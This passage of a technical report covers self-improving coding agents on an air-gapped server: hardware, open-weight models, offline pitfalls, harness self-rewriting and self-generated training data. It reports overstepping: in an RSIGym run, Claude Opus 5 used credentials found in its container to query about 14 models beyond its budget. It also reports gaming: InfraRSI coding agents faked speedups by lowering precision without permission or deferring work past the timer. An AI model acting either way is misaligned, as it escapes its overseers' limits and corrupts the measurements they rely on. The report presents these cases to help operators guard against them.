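A text of the model's full standard length, 262,144 tokens, therefore needs a 17 GB cache. One accelerator can hold the 16-bit weights (55 GB) and the cache for one such text, or the 8-bit weights and the caches for two. Operators can fit more attempts by limiting their length. Red Hat's guide to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, recommends such a limit when a model's default length causes memory problems (*vLLM server arguments*).

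Running many attempts at once matters because a single attempt is slow. The accelerator must read all of the weights from its memory to generate a token. At the H100's 3.35 TB per second, reading 55 GB of weights takes about 16 milliseconds, so one attempt gets at most about 60 tokens per second unless the model drafts several tokens at once. Attempts that run together share each read of the weights.

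Each trial of a new harness uses accelerators that could otherwise be producing training data. The verifier mostly uses the CPUs. If a test suite takes ten minutes on four cores, the server's 112 cores can complete 168 runs per hour. With a test run after each of five file changes per bug, the tests for 100 bugs would take about three hours, and faster accelerators wouldn't shorten that time.

### Choosing the base model

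Suppliers of the leading closed models don't release the weights, so the company needs an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Gillin (2026) notes in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that these models range from less than 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, and that the download may not include the training data, source code or training methods. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026.

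An incomplete release is usually enough for improving a model, since neither an adapter nor full training requires the original data. But without that data, the company cannot check whether the training text included a public test or something planted by an attacker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists a few model families that come with training data and code, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2. A company that worries more about hidden flaws than about performance could start with one of those.

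On a single server, the main choice is between a smaller model that the system can retrain completely and a larger one that starts out more capable.

Qwen3.8-27B is an example of the smaller kind. Qwen reports that the model solves 61.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, and scores 73.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work through a command line. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Mozilla, but has about a hundred times as many parameters. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of its weights as 1.56 TB. That is more than twice the server's accelerator memory, so the bug-fixing company could not run Kimi K3 at a useful speed.

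GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is between the two. vLLM's *GLM-5.3-Flash* describes a model with 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of which are used for each token, and spreads it across eight accelerators. Its 8-bit weights take up about 320 GB. It needs less arithmetic per token than Qwen3.8-27B because it uses fewer parameters for each one, but the server can hold only one copy of it, compared with eight of Qwen3.8-27B. Full training would take about 5 TB of memory.

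Mistral Large 4, released by the French company Mistral in October 2026, is larger still, with 1 trillion parameters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a lower-precision version runs on four B200 or B300 accelerators, both newer than the H100. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would need at least 500 GB, so even if it ran on the example server, it would leave little memory for caches or training.

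| Model | Size of weights | Licence | Use on the example server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55 GB at 16 bits | Apache 2.0 | Serving, adapters and full training |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | About 320 GB at 8 bits | MIT | Serving, possibly adapters |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | Custom | Too large |

Skill at finding bugs also makes a model harder to confine. Stanciuc reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 79% and GLM-5.3-Flash 74% on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch real memory-safety bugs.

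Licences seldom prevent a company from using a model only to fix its own bugs. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, lists Qwen3.8-27B under the Apache 2.0 licence, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3-Flash has an MIT licence. Both licences allow commercial use and modification as long as the user keeps the required notices. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, report that Google and Meta adopted Apache 2.0 in 2026, while the Chinese developers of the strongest open models became more restrictive.

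Most of the new restrictions concern companies that sell access to models. Kimi K3's licence requires such a company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in 12 months. The larger GLM-5.3 requires a security review, but only above $10 billion. MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, has a revenue threshold and a list of prohibited uses. The clauses for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also cover "derivative works", which presumably include retrained models. A company that might one day sell its improved bug-fixer should read the licence before it starts training, because local training will not remove the original terms.

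On a connected system, one model can do the work while a stronger hosted one writes training examples and a third judges the results. On the server, the same model may have to be worker, teacher and judge. The operators can run copies of it with different instructions or adapters, but the copies will tend to have the same blind spots. If the worker makes an error about how a library handles dates, the judge may well accept it. Mechanical verifiers avoid part of this problem. A second model from a different developer also helps, and it takes up only a few hundred gigabytes of disk space.

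Swapping models takes time, however, and vLLM's instructions for GLM-5.3-Flash allow up to an hour for the model to start. The system could run Qwen3.8-27B as its worker all week and load GLM-5.3-Flash on Sunday to review the results. A spare model is also useful if the first one has an unexpected weakness. *AI in the Dark* (Gheorghe-Roman, 2026) describes putting an AI service into production in an air-gapped defense system, where one difficulty was "hallucination you can't fix by swapping an API".

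### What to load

Software suppliers publish lists that make a good starting point for stocking the machine. GitLab, a platform for storing and testing code, has one for running its AI agents without internet access. It includes the serving program vLLM (9 GiB), two smaller programs (about 0.5 GiB each) and a 24-billion-parameter model (about 48 GB). The three programs come as container images, which package a program with most of what it needs to run, but customers have to install the accelerator drivers and supporting libraries separately.

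The company should test its base model with its own harness, because a model can support ordinary chat but have only limited functions as an agent, as GitLab's example model does. Published scores are not enough, since they may come from a different harness. Qwen, for instance, ran several of its coding tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness.

GitLab's list would be enough for a static system, but a self-improving one also needs practice tasks, verifiers, training text and space for the versions it creates. The table gives a plan for the example server. The model file sizes come from the figures above, and the other entries are planning allowances.

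| Item | Contents | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Qwen3.8-27B at 16 and 8 bits, GLM-5.3-Flash at 8 bits | 0.4 TB |
| System software | Container images, drivers, installers, and source code for the serving and training programs | 0.1 TB |
| Packages | Every version that the company's repositories have used since the oldest practice bug | 1 TB |
| Code and reference text | Repositories with their full history, bug reports, manuals, and an encyclopedia | 0.5 TB |
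| General training text | 100 billion tokens of prose and code | 0.4 TB |
| Verifiers and test sets | 1,000 old bugs, each with a 2 GB container in which its tests run | 2 TB |
| Saved versions | Ten full training states of 324 GB each, retrained weights and several hundred adapters | 4 TB |
| Logs | Transcripts, test results and system records | 2 TB |
| **Total** | | **10.4 TB** |

Operators can easily underestimate which packages the machine needs. The latest versions are not enough, because an old bug may appear only with the versions of other software that the company used at the time. Copying every package is impractical, since the Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python software, takes up well over ten terabytes. The operators can instead build every repository as it stood at the date of each practice bug and record what the build downloads. They should add common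 tools that the repositories have never used, because the agent may propose a change that needs one.

For training text, computing time is a tighter limit than disk space. Hugging Face's web text dataset, FineWeb, had 15 trillion tokens and took up 44 TB when it came out in 2024. BigCode's source code dataset, The Stack v2, also from 2024, takes up 67.5 TB. Neither fits on the server's disks, and training the 27-billion-parameter model once through FineWeb would take 24 years. Even the 100 billion tokens in the table would take about two months. The company needs general text mainly to mix with the agent's own transcripts, so that training on bug fixes doesn't weaken the model's other skills. Reference text is smaller. The English Wikipedia's articles took up about 24 GB in 2024, compressed and without images.

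A large stock of code and packages can spoil the tests. When Qwen tested models on generating whole repositories, it disabled commands for downloading those repositories so that the models couldn't copy the answers. An air gap blocks such downloads, but the answer may already be on the disk. If one of the practice bugs is in a library that the company publishes, the package collection may include the next version, with the bug fixed. The repositories' full history may also contain the fix. The operators should give the agent only code and packages from before each fix.

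The plan uses only a third of the disk space, and the company should use the rest for a second copy. By default, the eight data drives form a RAID 0 array, which spreads files across all of them without duplication, so one failed drive can destroy all the data. NVIDIA calls this storage a data cache, and a cache normally has an original elsewhere. Arranging the drives in mirrored pairs instead would still leave about 15 TB. The company also needs a backup outside the server, because mirroring copies accidental deletions too.

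The room should also hold at least one spare power supply, along with spare drives, fans and cables. The server has six power supplies and needs at least three to start, and NVIDIA tells owners to replace a failed one immediately. A failed drive may contain the company's code, so it should not go back to the supplier for a refund. The server can draw 10.2 kilowatts and should not run in a room above 30 °C, so the cooling needs an alarm that somebody nearby will hear. The server also has a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network port. Connecting that port to the building's network would end the air gap, even if the server had no other network connection.

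### What fails without a network

Some programs stop with a clear error message when they cannot reach the internet. Others slow down, lose a function or wait indefinitely. GitLab's software normally contacts a customer website, and the instructions for offline use replace that address with a local one. Without this change, every request can take an extra 20 seconds, so an agent that makes 50 requests per bug could take almost 17 minutes longer on each attempt. If attempts have a time limit, the verifier would record many failures caused by the wrong address rather than the agent's ability, and the improvement loop might then change the harness to make fewer requests.

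GitLab requires customers to obtain an exemption from its online licensing before they buy the offline version. Other commercial tools, such as compilers and test programs, may contact their suppliers to check their licences only once a month or once a year, so a test on the first day would not reveal that they need a connection.

Many programs also download parts of themselves when they start. NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* explains that the containers for the company's serving software do not include the model's weights, which the program downloads at startup unless it finds a local copy. In one configuration, the program also looks for a file it created during an earlier connected run, and if the file is missing, it tries to create it again and fails. Older versions of GitLab's container for running agents lack a command-line tool and download it for each job. The chat program h2oGPT has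 two offline settings, and with the weaker one its web page still loads fonts from Google.

Setting HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 makes vLLM find a previously downloaded model without trying the network, according to *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, a discussion on vLLM's forum. Red Hat's sample command sets this option to 0, so an operator who copies the command has to change it to 1.

Telemetry, the automatic reporting of how people use a program, is a greater risk before the server is closed than afterward. vLLM collects details such as the number and type of accelerators and the kind of model, unless the user opts out. These reports cannot leave the air-gapped server, but a connected machine on which the company prepares the software will send them. The operators should switch telemetry off on both machines.

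Certificates and the clock can cause problems later. Programs on the server may use certificates to confirm they are talking to the right local service, and certificates expire. GitLab's instructions, for example, include a step for making a container tool trust a certificate the company issued itself. A connected server can renew its certificates automatically and correct its clock from the internet, but on the isolated server someone has to issue new certificates by hand, and the clock slowly drifts. If a dead battery resets the clock to an earlier year, current certificates may appear not yet valid. Wrong dates also make logs harder to compare and can cause date-dependent tests to fail.

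### Rehearsing the disconnection

The company should test the server by erasing it and rebuilding it from the copies it plans to rely on. Disconnecting the cable and checking that everything still works is not enough, because files from earlier downloads can hide what is missing. GitLab's health check is not enough either, because it confirms that the parts can communicate and that the licence is valid but doesn't test whether the model answers.

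The rehearsal should come before anyone loads the company's code, because it will almost certainly reveal missing files, and reconnecting the server to fetch them is harmless only while the server holds nothing secret. The rehearsal can use a public repository with known bugs instead of the company's own.

1. With the network still connected, run the agent on 100 bugs from the public repository and save the results.
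2. Disconnect every cable, remove any wireless card and erase the drives.
3. Reinstall the operating system, drivers, serving program, training program and models from local copies, following only the written instructions.
4. Build a few repositories from scratch, including old versions, and run their tests.
5. Run the same 100 bugs again and compare the results one by one. Search the transcripts and system logs for failed attempts to reach an outside address.
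6. Run one full improvement loop with a harness edit. Then train a small adapter, load it, test it and return to the earlier version.
7. Restart the server, restore a deleted file from the backup, and set the clock forward by a year to see which licences and certificates expire.

The fifth step requires some judgment because an agent's results vary between runs. If it fixed 41 bugs with a connection and 38 without, the difference may be chance, but not if the three extra failures all have errors about the same missing package.

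Whenever a step fails, the operators should add the missing item to the stock, correct the instructions and start again from the second step. Ideally, someone who didn't write the instructions carries out the last rehearsal, since the writer will fill in gaps from memory. When the sequence works without any additions, the company can bring in its own repositories on a disk and leave the network cables unplugged. After that, staff will have to carry in anything the company forgot by hand, along with every later update.

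## Letting the system rewrite the program around its model

Rewriting the harness needs a network less than any other kind of self-improvement. It requires a model to propose edits, source code the model is allowed to change, and tests to score the result, all of which are on the closed server's disks.

The idea is older than language models. Ren and colleagues include in its history EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to remove the useless ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, would change its code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Nobody can prove that about a practical coding agent, so current systems try each change on a set of tasks and compare scores.

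### Keeping an archive of past versions

The bug-fixing loop described so far keeps one version and replaces it only when a copy scores higher. It can get stuck, because some useful features lower the score until a later edit makes them work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of past versions so that the search could return to any of them. One round goes as follows:

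1. The search program picks a parent from the archive. High scores improve a version's odds, and so does having few offspring, but every version keeps some chance.
2. A model reads the logs of the parent's attempts and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts ten benchmark tasks in a sandbox. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest candidates go on to 200.
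5. If the copy runs and can still edit code, the search program stores it in the archive with its results. Otherwise, the program discards it.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, starting from an agent with two tools, one that ran shell commands and one that could only view or replace whole files. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the useful changes were mundane, such as letting the agent view a range of lines, replace a single passage, or make several attempts at a bug and have a model choose the best one.

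The best SWE-bench version descended from two versions that had scored worse than their own parents. The simple bug-fixing loop would have deleted both. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the search did worse. It also did worse when the original agent wrote every edit, with scores rising early and then leveling off. This is some evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

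An archive of text files takes up almost no space, so the main demand on the machine is testing. By the earlier estimate, the example server's processors need about three hours to run the tests for 100 bugs. Testing 80 versions on 60 bugs each would take six days.

### Getting more from each test

Later systems try to learn more from fewer attempts. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* starts from the observation that a version's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. When it chooses a version to edit, it therefore counts the successes and failures of the version's whole family line. For each candidate it draws a random number from the distribution

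Beta(κ(1 + successes), κ(1 + failures))

and picks the candidate with the highest draw. The constant κ sets how closely the draws cluster around their average. Suppose κ is 1, one family has solved 8 of 10 tasks and another has solved 2 of 2. Both average 0.75, but the second family's draws vary more because the search knows less about it. The search therefore keeps giving little-tested versions a chance without ignoring the record of the others.

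*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing but changed what the editing model reads. The Darwin and Huxley systems base each edit on a single failed attempt, while the Mendel system usually gives the model two records to compare. The records may come from the same agent on two tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness, or from two agents on the same task. If one of those two agents succeeded, the model looks for a behavior that the other could adopt.

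Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why comparison should help. Suppose an agent has L parts, each task depends on k of them, and one defective part causes a failure. After one failure, the defect could be in any of the k parts, so a random guess is right with probability 1/k. If two failures have the same cause, the defective part must be one that both tasks use. On average the number of such parts is

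1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1).

With 100 parts and 5 per task, two failed tasks that share a faulty part have about 1.16 parts in common on average, and the chance of editing the right part rises from 20% to at least 86%. Real failures are rarely this simple, because two bugs may have unrelated causes and the model still has to identify what the two logs have in common.

The Mendel system's advantage over the Huxley system varied by benchmark. Each search used 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Mendel system went from 41 solved to 47 and the Huxley system reached 44, but a three-task lead could be luck. The gap was much larger on a small Polyglot subset, where the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% with Mendel and to 77.9% with Huxley. The best Mendel version then solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full Polyglot set, most of which had not been used in the search. Its changes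 also raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley version's score fell to 13.3%.

These searches ran on eight H100s, like those in the example server. The SWE-bench search took 96 hours and the Polyglot search took 40. A company with similar hardware could expect a couple of dozen edits to take a few days, and the agent would do little other work during that time.

### Improving without benchmark scores

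*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removed benchmark tasks from the search. Its agent reads detailed records of its earlier attempts to edit itself, including failed commands and files it had trouble reading, then changes its code to prevent the same problems. It makes these changes to a copy, leaving the running agent untouched, and the copy does the next round of editing. Two lines of agents, one told to add abilities and the other to get better at changing course, read each other's records for ten generations.

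In the fifth generation, a version in one lineage changed its search tool to shorten long lines in the results by keeping only the beginning and end, which could hide the matching text in the middle. A version in the other lineage noticed the problem in the records and centered each excerpt on the match. In the seventh generation, the first lineage reproduced the fault and adopted the repair. Some of these tools were also useful outside self-editing. Agents used their new text search on 8.6% of benchmark tasks in one setting and 23.6% in another. None of them used a tool for reading editing records, which had no purpose in ordinary work.

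After ten generations, Yang and colleagues tested the final versions. With DeepSeek models, the two lines solved 73.0% and 71.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, up from 65.2%, and both rose from 81.7% to 86.7% on SWE-bench Verified. But one line fell from 68.3% to 66.7% on a set of bugs in eight programming languages. Without tests during the search, a harmful edit can be passed on to later versions, so the operators still need to test the last few versions before adopting one.

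The DeepSeek search cost $4.03, about half as much as two searches that tested every version on ten tasks. It produced about 579,000 tokens of output. The example server would need less than three hours to generate that much at the 60 tokens per second estimated earlier for a single attempt, plus time to read the records and run local checks. The company could run such a search overnight and use its scarce test time to evaluate the results.

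Yang and colleagues also had the original agent write all the edits, as in the Darwin experiment. With DeepSeek models, the original agent solved 98 of 120 SWE-bench tasks, and the two final versions it produced solved 99 and 102. When each new agent took over the editing, both final versions solved 104. Better editors may account for part of the gain, but a difference of a few tasks in one search is weak evidence that the process is recursive.

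### RSIGym: one agent improves another

In the systems above, the same model usually works on the tasks and on the code. RSIGym, an experimental environment from October 2026, separates the two jobs. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, give a research agent the job of improving a target system, which consists of a model and its harness. The research agent works in a small container without accelerators. It uses five services over a network:

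- one trains adapters for the target model
- one runs the target model
- one provides stronger models that can write training examples or judge answers
- one scores a model and harness on a benchmark
- one provides sandboxes for other computation

An authorization service checks every request against the run's permissions and budget, usually $500, so the research agent has to choose between, say, one large evaluation and several small ones. The budget covers the five services but not running the research agent itself, which Meng and colleagues pay for separately. For harness experiments, they block the training service and the stronger models, so only the target's code can change.

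In one such run, the research agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the target was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with an existing harness called DSH. Opus 5 ran the original harness, read the logs and found three faults:

- The target could stop work when its output reached the length limit and broke off.
- It could accept its own claim to have finished without checking.
- It could shut down background services that the task still needed.

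Opus 5 changed the control loop to continue after a cutoff, keep the services running and require checks that run commands before finishing. With the weights fixed, the Terminal-Bench score rose from 0.3034 to 0.4082, or from 81 to 109 successes in 267 attempts (three at each of 89 tasks).

| Terminal-Bench tasks, out of 89 | Original harness | Rewritten harness |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on all three attempts | 15 | 26 |
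| Solved at least once | 41 | 48 |

Much of the improvement was in reliability. The target model could already solve many of these tasks some of the time, and the new harness made it do so more consistently. Most of the gain came with the first rewrite, and later versions scored about the same. A company may therefore get most of the benefit by fixing a few obvious faults, without a long search. But this was a single run, and the research agent had worked with the same tasks used for the final score, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

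The example server could provide local versions of most of these services with its training program, vLLM, verifiers and containers, but not access to stronger models. The budget would be in accelerator-hours instead of dollars, and it would need protection from the agent. In a run that Meng and colleagues stopped and excluded, Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model in its container and used them to query about 14 models outside the budget. An agent on the server could bypass its limits by calling vLLM directly, so the serving program should enforce them, because harness edits can't change that program.

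### Which model writes the edits

In several of these experiments, only the container running the agent's code was offline. A much stronger model in a company's data center wrote the edits. An air-gapped server can run the same kind of container but can't access that model.

| System | Model that wrote the edits | Network access during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through its supplier's online service | Limited in the sandboxes |
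| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the researchers' own accelerators | None in the containers |
| SelfSearch | GPT-5.6 Sol, hosted by OpenAI, or DeepSeek V4 Pro | None in the containers where agents edited themselves |
| RSIGym's harness run | Claude Opus 5, hosted by Anthropic | Needed for every service |

The Mendel experiments came closest to running on an isolated server. A local model solved the tasks and rewrote the harness, and the researchers used an outside service only to test whether the finished harness also worked with DeepSeek's models. The machines were part of a computing cluster, so they were not air-gapped, but the search apparently needed nothing from outside.

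Diagnosis is the main thing that gets worse on a closed machine. A weaker model can still write valid code, but it may misread why an attempt failed and fix the wrong thing. In RSIGym, results varied widely with the choice of researcher. Six models each tried to improve the same target and could change both its harness and its training. Starting from 17.7% on SWE-bench Verified, one raised the score only to 18.7% and another to 53.3%. Persistence probably explains part of this difference, since the GPT models tended to stop much sooner than the others. The operators of a closed server can make the loop continue, but that may not be enough. When Qwen3.8-27B, the example server's main candidate, acted as both researcher and target in RSIGym, it achieved no overall gain.

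Liu and colleagues argue that a good editor needs general reasoning more than coding skill. They repeated the SWE-bench search with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model that specializes in code but does worse on science and mathematics questions. Its score rose from 20 tasks solved to 25, while the smaller general model's had risen from 41 to 47. The argument is plausible, but this experiment gives it little support, because the gains differ by only one task and most of the gap between the final scores existed at the start.

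The company can make up for some of the loss before it closes the server. During the connected rehearsal, a hosted model could improve the harness on public repositories, and the operators could then load the result. Harness changes often carry over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the harness they had evolved with an older Claude model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original harness. In SelfSearch, harnesses written by GPT-5.6 Sol raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 81.7% to 83.3% and 85.0%, less than the 86.7% it reached with harnesses from its own model family. After closure, the local model would start from a harness without the most obvious faults, although it might find less to improve.

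### Rewriting the training and serving code

A system can also rewrite the code that runs or trains its model. The usual target is a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, is an early example of the general method. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) groups it with systems that use a language model to supply the mutations in an evolutionary search. The model alters a program, an automatic test scores it, and the programs that score well become starting points for further changes.

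By November 2026, such searches had produced kernels 4.4 times as fast as the reference versions on 209 public benchmark problems. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Amazon system that achieved this, which keeps an archive of working kernels for each problem. The system ran more than a thousand agents at once, but the rate at which it could reliably measure speed limited its progress. That limit would be severe on a server with eight accelerators, because each kernel needs an accelerator to itself while the system times it.

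An employee who understands the accelerators, or a good collection of reference kernels on the disk, could save the server a lot of searching for faster kernels. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest to write faster kernels for serving models. Agents working with human guidance beat the baseline by factors of 1.12 to 29.68, while fully autonomous agents produced slower kernels.

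A much faster kernel may speed up training only slightly if the program spends most of its time elsewhere. *InfraRSI* (2026) measures the whole training process. In one test on eight H100s, the same hardware as the example server, the system made training of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model 1.73 times as fast. Useful work rose from 25.3% to 43.8% of the accelerators' peak arithmetic. The earlier plan for the server assumed 40%, so the company may need this kind of tuning to reach the amount of computing it planned for the year.

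Much of the gain came from using memory better. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save space and recompute them later. InfraRSI first switched to kernels that need less memory, which left enough room to keep the intermediate results and process two examples at a time. InfraRSI also trained Qwen3.8-27B 1.55 times as fast on eight H200s, which have more memory. The gain on the example server might be smaller, since full training of that model leaves less memory to spare.

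The language model's predictions of which changes would help correlated negatively with the measured speedups. For one model being optimized, it predicted that compiling the program would save 2%, but compiling raised the speed by 55%. InfraRSI therefore tests some changes with low predicted gains and updates its estimates from the results. The search probably used a hosted language model, since its reported costs include API fees. But because measurements correct so many of the language model's errors, a weaker local one may be less of a handicap here than in rewriting a harness.

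Speed is also easy to fake. In the InfraRSI experiments, some coding agents changed how much data each training step processed, lowered the numerical precision without permission, or postponed part of the work until the timer stopped. The system fixes the amount of work and the allowed error in advance, applies 16 automatic checks, and times the best candidates against the original again. A recheck of 1,212 stored runs rejected 400, mostly because they crashed or failed to finish. The automatic checks missed the postponed work, and only a review of the source code found it. Operators of a closed server should therefore have someone read any new training code, even if its timing looks good.

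Timings are also reliable only when the machine is running little else. Repeated measurements of the same program differed by 0.04% to 0.10% on dedicated servers, but by more than 6% on some shared ones. If the agent kept fixing bugs during a test, a pause in that work could make a kernel appear faster than it was.

Faster code returns time to the improvement loop. If a task takes up a share *f* of the accelerators' time and becomes *s* times as fast, the freed share is

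*f* × (1 − 1/*s*).

In the earlier plan, training takes a quarter of the time, so a speedup of 1.73 frees 10.5% of the total, or about 38 days a year. Serving the model takes the other three-quarters, so a speedup of only 1.2 would free 12.5%. The system could use the time for more attempts at bugs, longer training or trials of new harnesses. Finding a speedup can also be quick. In one InfraRSI test that began with records from other types of accelerators, nine trials and about three accelerator-hours produced most of the speedup. The company could load such records before it closes the server.

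None of InfraRSI's experiments measures whether the saved time leads to further improvements, and any such improvements would be limited. A program that already uses 43.8% of the accelerators' peak can become at most 2.3 times as fast unless it does less arithmetic. The test suites, which run on the ordinary processors, would also take as long as before.

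## Training the model on data made inside

A better harness helps the model use its existing skills more fully. Giving it new skills usually means training it on new examples, which have to come from the agent's own work or the files on the closed server's disks.

The agent can produce plenty of text, but it can't reliably tell which text is good enough to train on. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue that a system like this needs a check outside the model, because output can be coherent and still wrong. They doubt that a second model is enough, since two models that grade each other can come to reward the same mistakes.

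### Where new information can come from

Ren and colleagues sort the signals used to update a model's weights into examples the model writes, its judgments of its own output, and its experience of acting in an environment. Experience matters most on an air-gapped machine because it can show that the model is wrong.

The bug-fixing agent gets its experience from the verifier, which runs a test suite to check whether each new patch passes. Each result supplies an average of one bit of information if passing and failing are equally likely, and less otherwise. The average is 0.72 bits if the agent fixes 20% of its bugs and 0.14 bits if it fixes 2%. A simulator can supply more because it reports what happens after every action. For example, a program that controls a robot arm could practice on a simulated arm and learn how far each movement missed.

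The documents on the disks contain facts that the weights lack, such as how the company's database handles errors. People also add information. When a reviewer rejects a patch that passed every test, the verifier couldn't have supplied the reason, so the operators should record it in a form the system can train on.

### Learning from checked attempts

STaR, which researchers at Stanford and Google published in 2022, is an early example of a language model learning from its own checked answers:

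1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a set with known answers.
2. The system keeps the attempts that reach the right answer.
3. For each problem that the model got wrong, the system supplies the right answer as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The system trains the original model on everything it kept, then starts the next round with the result.

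On the server, hidden tests would replace known answers. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 practice bugs and 20% of the attempts pass. At the earlier estimate of 168 test runs per hour, the testing takes two days and yields 1,600 successful transcripts. Training on them once takes less than an hour. The hints are riskier here than in mathematics because an agent that has seen the fix may go straight to the right file, and a model trained on such transcripts could learn to guess instead of searching.

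STaR's gains look modest beside those of later methods. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. STaR raised the model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 44.0, while two self-play methods, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, raised it to 46.5 and 48.9.

STaR discards the failures that it can't turn into successes. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, can use them. In GRPO, a common version, the model attempts the same task several times and the training program compares each attempt's reward *r* with the group's average:

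A = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of eight patches pass, A is +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

The chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures depends on the success rate *p*:

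1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

At a success rate of 20%, 83% of the groups are useful. At 2%, only 15% are, and the agent would need 88 attempts per bug to reach 83%. A closed system therefore learns fastest from tasks it can already do some of the time. For harder tasks, it needs either far more computing or easier tasks that lead up to them.

### When the verifier is wrong

A test suite checks only part of what a program should do, so some bad patches pass. Suppose that a suite passes every good patch and also a share *f* of the bad ones. The share of accepted patches that are correct is then

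*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If *f* is 5% and the agent succeeds 20% of the time, 83% of the accepted patches are correct. (The match with the earlier 83% is a coincidence.) At a success rate of 2%, only 29% are correct. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct and pass the tests, but 49 of the 980 incorrect ones also pass. The hardest bugs therefore produce the fewest accepted patches to train on, and the smallest share of those are correct. The operators could leave out bugs that the agent almost never fixes, or write more tests for them.

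Even so, a set of patches that is 29% correct is much better than the original set, which was 2% correct. Training can still help if the verifier's mistakes are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines J as the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass. It shows that, in a simplified version of GRPO, accuracy rises if J is above zero and falls if J is below zero. For the 5% verifier, J is 0.95.

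Experiments suggest that training tolerates a good deal of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. When they reversed results for up to 20% of the groups of attempts, the average score stayed within one point of the score with correct results, and at 30% it stayed within about two. The actual losses could be larger, given the margins of error. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially. Each run took about 64 accelerator-hours, or eight hours on a machine like the example server.

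But Plesner and colleagues sampled the errors again each time the model saw a problem, whereas a real test suite makes the same mistake every time. If a suite never checks leap years, every patch that mishandles them can pass, and the model gets no signal against that error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with real, incomplete test suites. On average, wrong answers that passed did not become more common. But in the same run, close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an inspection could have identified in advance. The average can therefore stay flat while the model is repeatedly rewarded for a few specific faults.

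Training works less well when a model's judgment replaces real tests. Plesner and colleagues also had a model act as a judge, predicting whether each test would pass instead of running it. Training with real tests raised the score from 0.487 to a peak of 0.900. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave 0.871 and with a 4-billion-parameter judge 0.704, although each judge had only one run. A company that already has tests should run them and use a local judge only for qualities that tests can't measure.

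### Letting the system set its own tasks

The 1,000 practice bugs will eventually stop being useful, because after several rounds the agent will fix many of them every time and the rest almost never. In self-play, the system makes new tasks that it can solve only some of the time.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both write and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle is built around a program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. For the first two kinds, a round works as follows:

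1. The model reads a few earlier puzzles and writes a new program and input.
2. The system runs the program twice in Python. It discards the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a banned package or gives two different outputs.
3. The model attempts the puzzle several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. The training program rewards correct answers. It also rewards the puzzle itself with 1 minus the success rate, or with nothing if the model always or never succeeded.

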